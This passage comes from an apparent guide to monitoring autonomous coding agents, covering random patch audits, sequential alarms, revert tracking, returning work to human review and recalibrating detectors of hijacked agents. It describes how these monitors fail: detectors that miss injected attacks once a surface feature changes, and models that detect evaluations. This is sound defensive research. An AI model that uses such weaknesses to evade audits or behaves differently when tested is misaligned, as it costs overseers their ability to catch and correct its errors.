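For most teams, a simpler approach is to keep auditing a random sample of accepted patches. The agent shouldn't be able to tell which patches reviewers will check. The team can also inspect patches that look suspicious, but it should estimate the error rate from the random sample alone.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates how many random checks are needed to find at least one failure. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 checks give a 99% chance of finding one. A single failure is a useful alarm if failures should be very rare. But in the patch example, 20 audits would include at least one error about 60% of the time even at the old error rate of 4.5%.

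A sequential monitor runs the promotion test in reverse. To distinguish an error rate of 4.5% from one of 20.6%, it starts a ratio at 1 and multiplies it by about 4.5 for each wrong patch and by 0.83 for each correct one. The monitor resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1, because otherwise months of good work would push it so low that new errors would take a long time to raise it again. If the alarm is set to go off when the ratio reaches 1,000, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 audits apart, and the monitor detects the higher error rate after roughly 40 audits.

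The time needed for those 40 audits depends on the share of accepted patches that the team checks. The table is based on the assumption that, after the change, the gate accepts 340 patches per week.

| Share audited | Time to alarm | Accepted patches before alarm | Wrong ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 weeks | 4,000 | about 820 |
| 5% | 2.4 weeks | 800 | about 160 |
| 10% | 1.2 weeks | 400 | about 80 |
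| 25% | half a week | 160 | about 30 |

At ten minutes each, auditing 10% takes just under six hours a week. Any delay before reviewers reach the patches adds to these times.

Smaller rises in the failure rate are much harder to detect. *Conformance as a Distribution* also simulates a monitor that checks every result and hands the work to a fallback when it raises an alarm. When the failure rate rose from 2% to 20%, the monitor always detected the change, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor detected the change within the next 1,000 tasks in only 45% of trials, after 490 tasks on average. If the monitor checked only a tenth of the results, those delays would be roughly ten times as long. A monitor that resets its ratio and is tuned to the smaller rise would need about 130 audits to detect it, but would occasionally raise a false alarm.

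In the simulation with the larger rise, monitoring cut failures from about 220 to 41 per 2,000 tasks. The fallback handled about 945 tasks and prevented about 179 failures, so it is worthwhile only if the extra cost of using it for a task is less than about a fifth of the cost of a failure.

Even a well-designed monitor can miss a change if it measures the wrong thing. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) studies teams that release changes based on offline tests and check some of them against real outcomes. In one simulated case, the tests stopped predicting the outcomes, but the monitor detected this in only 1.7% of runs. According to the paper, a small error in the estimate of normal performance can also accumulate over a long run, so the monitor may exceed its promised limit on false alarms.

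### Reverts and incidents

Reverts, bug reports and incidents take little extra work to collect because people already record them. They arrive late and miss many errors, but they cover all accepted work instead of a sample. If developers revert 40% of wrong patches within two weeks, the share of accepted patches reverted in that time would rise from 1.8% to 8.2%. For one week's 340 accepted patches, that is 28 reverts instead of the six expected at the old rate. The team would see this about three weeks after the change began, much sooner than with a 1% audit.

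A comparison of revert rates over time has to use patches of the same age, because developers have had less time to find faults in newer ones. It also assumes that developers remain equally likely to notice and revert an error. Security holes may go unnoticed for months, so a low revert rate is weak evidence that the patches are secure.

### Returning work to people

An alarm should automatically send the affected class of work back to human review, so the team needs enough reviewers for the extra load. In the example, people reviewed 340 of every 1,000 patches before the change. The fall in coverage alone raises that to 660, and closing the gate raises it to 1,000. If reviewers can't handle nearly three times their usual load, the agent has to submit less work, or reviewers will start approving patches without reading them.

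Missing audit results should trigger a return to review, just as bad results do, because the monitor itself can stop working. Like the approval queue she audited, one of Jarmak's automatic checks let changes through when a program it needed was missing.

### Recalibrating a failing detector

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) show why raising the threshold of a detector that gives too many alarms can make it look fixed when it isn't. They trained detectors to recognise hijacked agents from records of their tool calls, then tested them on a kind of work, such as email or coding, whose tools the detectors had never seen.

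One detector wrongly flagged 12 to 32% of harmless sessions with familiar tools and 50 to 72% with unfamiliar ones. Abbasi and colleagues then used 200 unlabelled sessions to choose a new threshold that would restore the old number of alerts. This lowered the average rate of wrong flags to between 22 and 31%.

Restoring the number of alerts doesn't make them more accurate, because a new threshold leaves the order of the scores unchanged. A second detector scored hijacked sessions above harmless ones in 92 to 97% of comparisons with familiar tools, but in only 64 to 74% with unfamiliar ones. Guessing would achieve 50%. After recalibration, it caught only 12 to 27% of hijacked sessions at an attack rate of 2%, which a team monitoring only the number of alerts would have missed.

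Abbasi and colleagues also found that the changing mix lowers precision, as it does in the patch example. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, the first detector raises about 12 false alerts for every true one, even with familiar tools. Its precision is 7.6%, with a range of 3.9 to 11.7% depending on how suspicious the harmless sessions look.

The detectors were simple and the training data was synthetic, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial products. The attackers also didn't adapt, which probably made the detectors look better than they are. When the researchers changed an attacker-controlled surface feature of the injected text, the first detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 3%, although they didn't check whether the altered attacks would still work. The results are good evidence that a team should label some of its own recent sessions before trusting a new threshold.

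### Measuring after the certificate

Performance can also differ between test and use because models sometimes detect that they are being tested. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) cites findings that language models can often detect evaluations (Needham et al., 2025) and that this has only a limited effect on their behaviour (Knecht et al., 2026). The size of the problem for coding agents is therefore uncertain, but a good test result may not carry over to real work. Random audits of live patches largely avoid the problem, because the agent is doing its ordinary job and has no information about which patches people will check.

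Singh proves that a one-time certificate cannot constrain behaviour that changes after it is issued. A stricter test beforehand doesn't remove this limit. Continued measurement helps because every later error counts as evidence against letting the agent keep its authority. The damage then depends mainly on how quickly the team notices the errors and withdraws that authority, not on how long the agent would otherwise have kept working.

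Singh tested this with simulated banking tasks in which an attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current reading. A monitor that permanently withdrew authority after an alarm reduced security violations per 24 tasks from 12.00 without monitoring to 3.81. It withdrew authority in 45 of 48 attacked runs and raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

The monitor also cut the average number of completed tasks from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about six violations, so most of the improvement came from stopping the agent, as revocation is meant to do. The monitor did little to make the agent safer while the agent was running.

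Singh also proves a limit on the number of errors before revocation. With a normal error rate of 2% and a 5% chance of a false alarm, there can be at most about 106 more errors than normal in 1,000 tasks, and 351 more in 10,000. This is far too loose to satisfy a 2% limit, but the excess grows only about threefold when the number of tasks grows tenfold, while without monitoring it could grow tenfold. The proof requires a trustworthy result for every task, so a team that audits only a sample gets weaker protection. Revocation also can't undo a leak or restore deleted data, which is why actions that risk either need approval every time.

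### When a gate's evidence expires

Jarmak treats an agent's record as evidence about a specific model version, set of prompts and harness revision, which may no longer hold if any of them changes. According to *Beyond Component Testing*, how to turn signs of drift into rules for retesting is an unsolved problem. The rules below are therefore a reasonable but unproven starting point.

| What happened | Evidence that expires | What the team needs before restoring authority |
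|---|---|---|
| The model, its settings, the prompt or the harness changed | Accepted-error bound and attack results | A new audit and new adaptive attacks |
| The verifier, its packages or the test environment changed | Both error bounds | A test on known good and bad patches, then a new audit |
| The mix of work changed, or coverage moved by more than ten points | Accepted-error bound | An audit of the new mix |
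| A new kind of attack appeared | Attack results | New adaptive attacks |
| The monitor raised an alarm or stopped working | All of it, for that class of work | A known cause, a repair and a new audit |
| Nothing visible happened for 90 days | Accepted-error bound | An audit of recent patches |

If a team applies the first row strictly, the gate could stay closed permanently. Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days in April 2026, while a sequential test takes at least 198 audits. A team can pin the harness version and install updates in batches, say every three months. For an urgent update, it could keep the gate open for easily reversible work and audit 25% of accepted patches until it has enough new evidence. It can't control the provider's servers this way, so it needs the 90-day limit and continuous audits even if its own software never changes.

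Late results can also overturn an audit that has passed. Jarmak points out that a merged patch isn't a success if someone later has to revert it, so the team should keep updating the original record. If someone found a fourth error a month after the audit of 400 patches, the verifier would no longer meet the 2% limit, and the gate should close.
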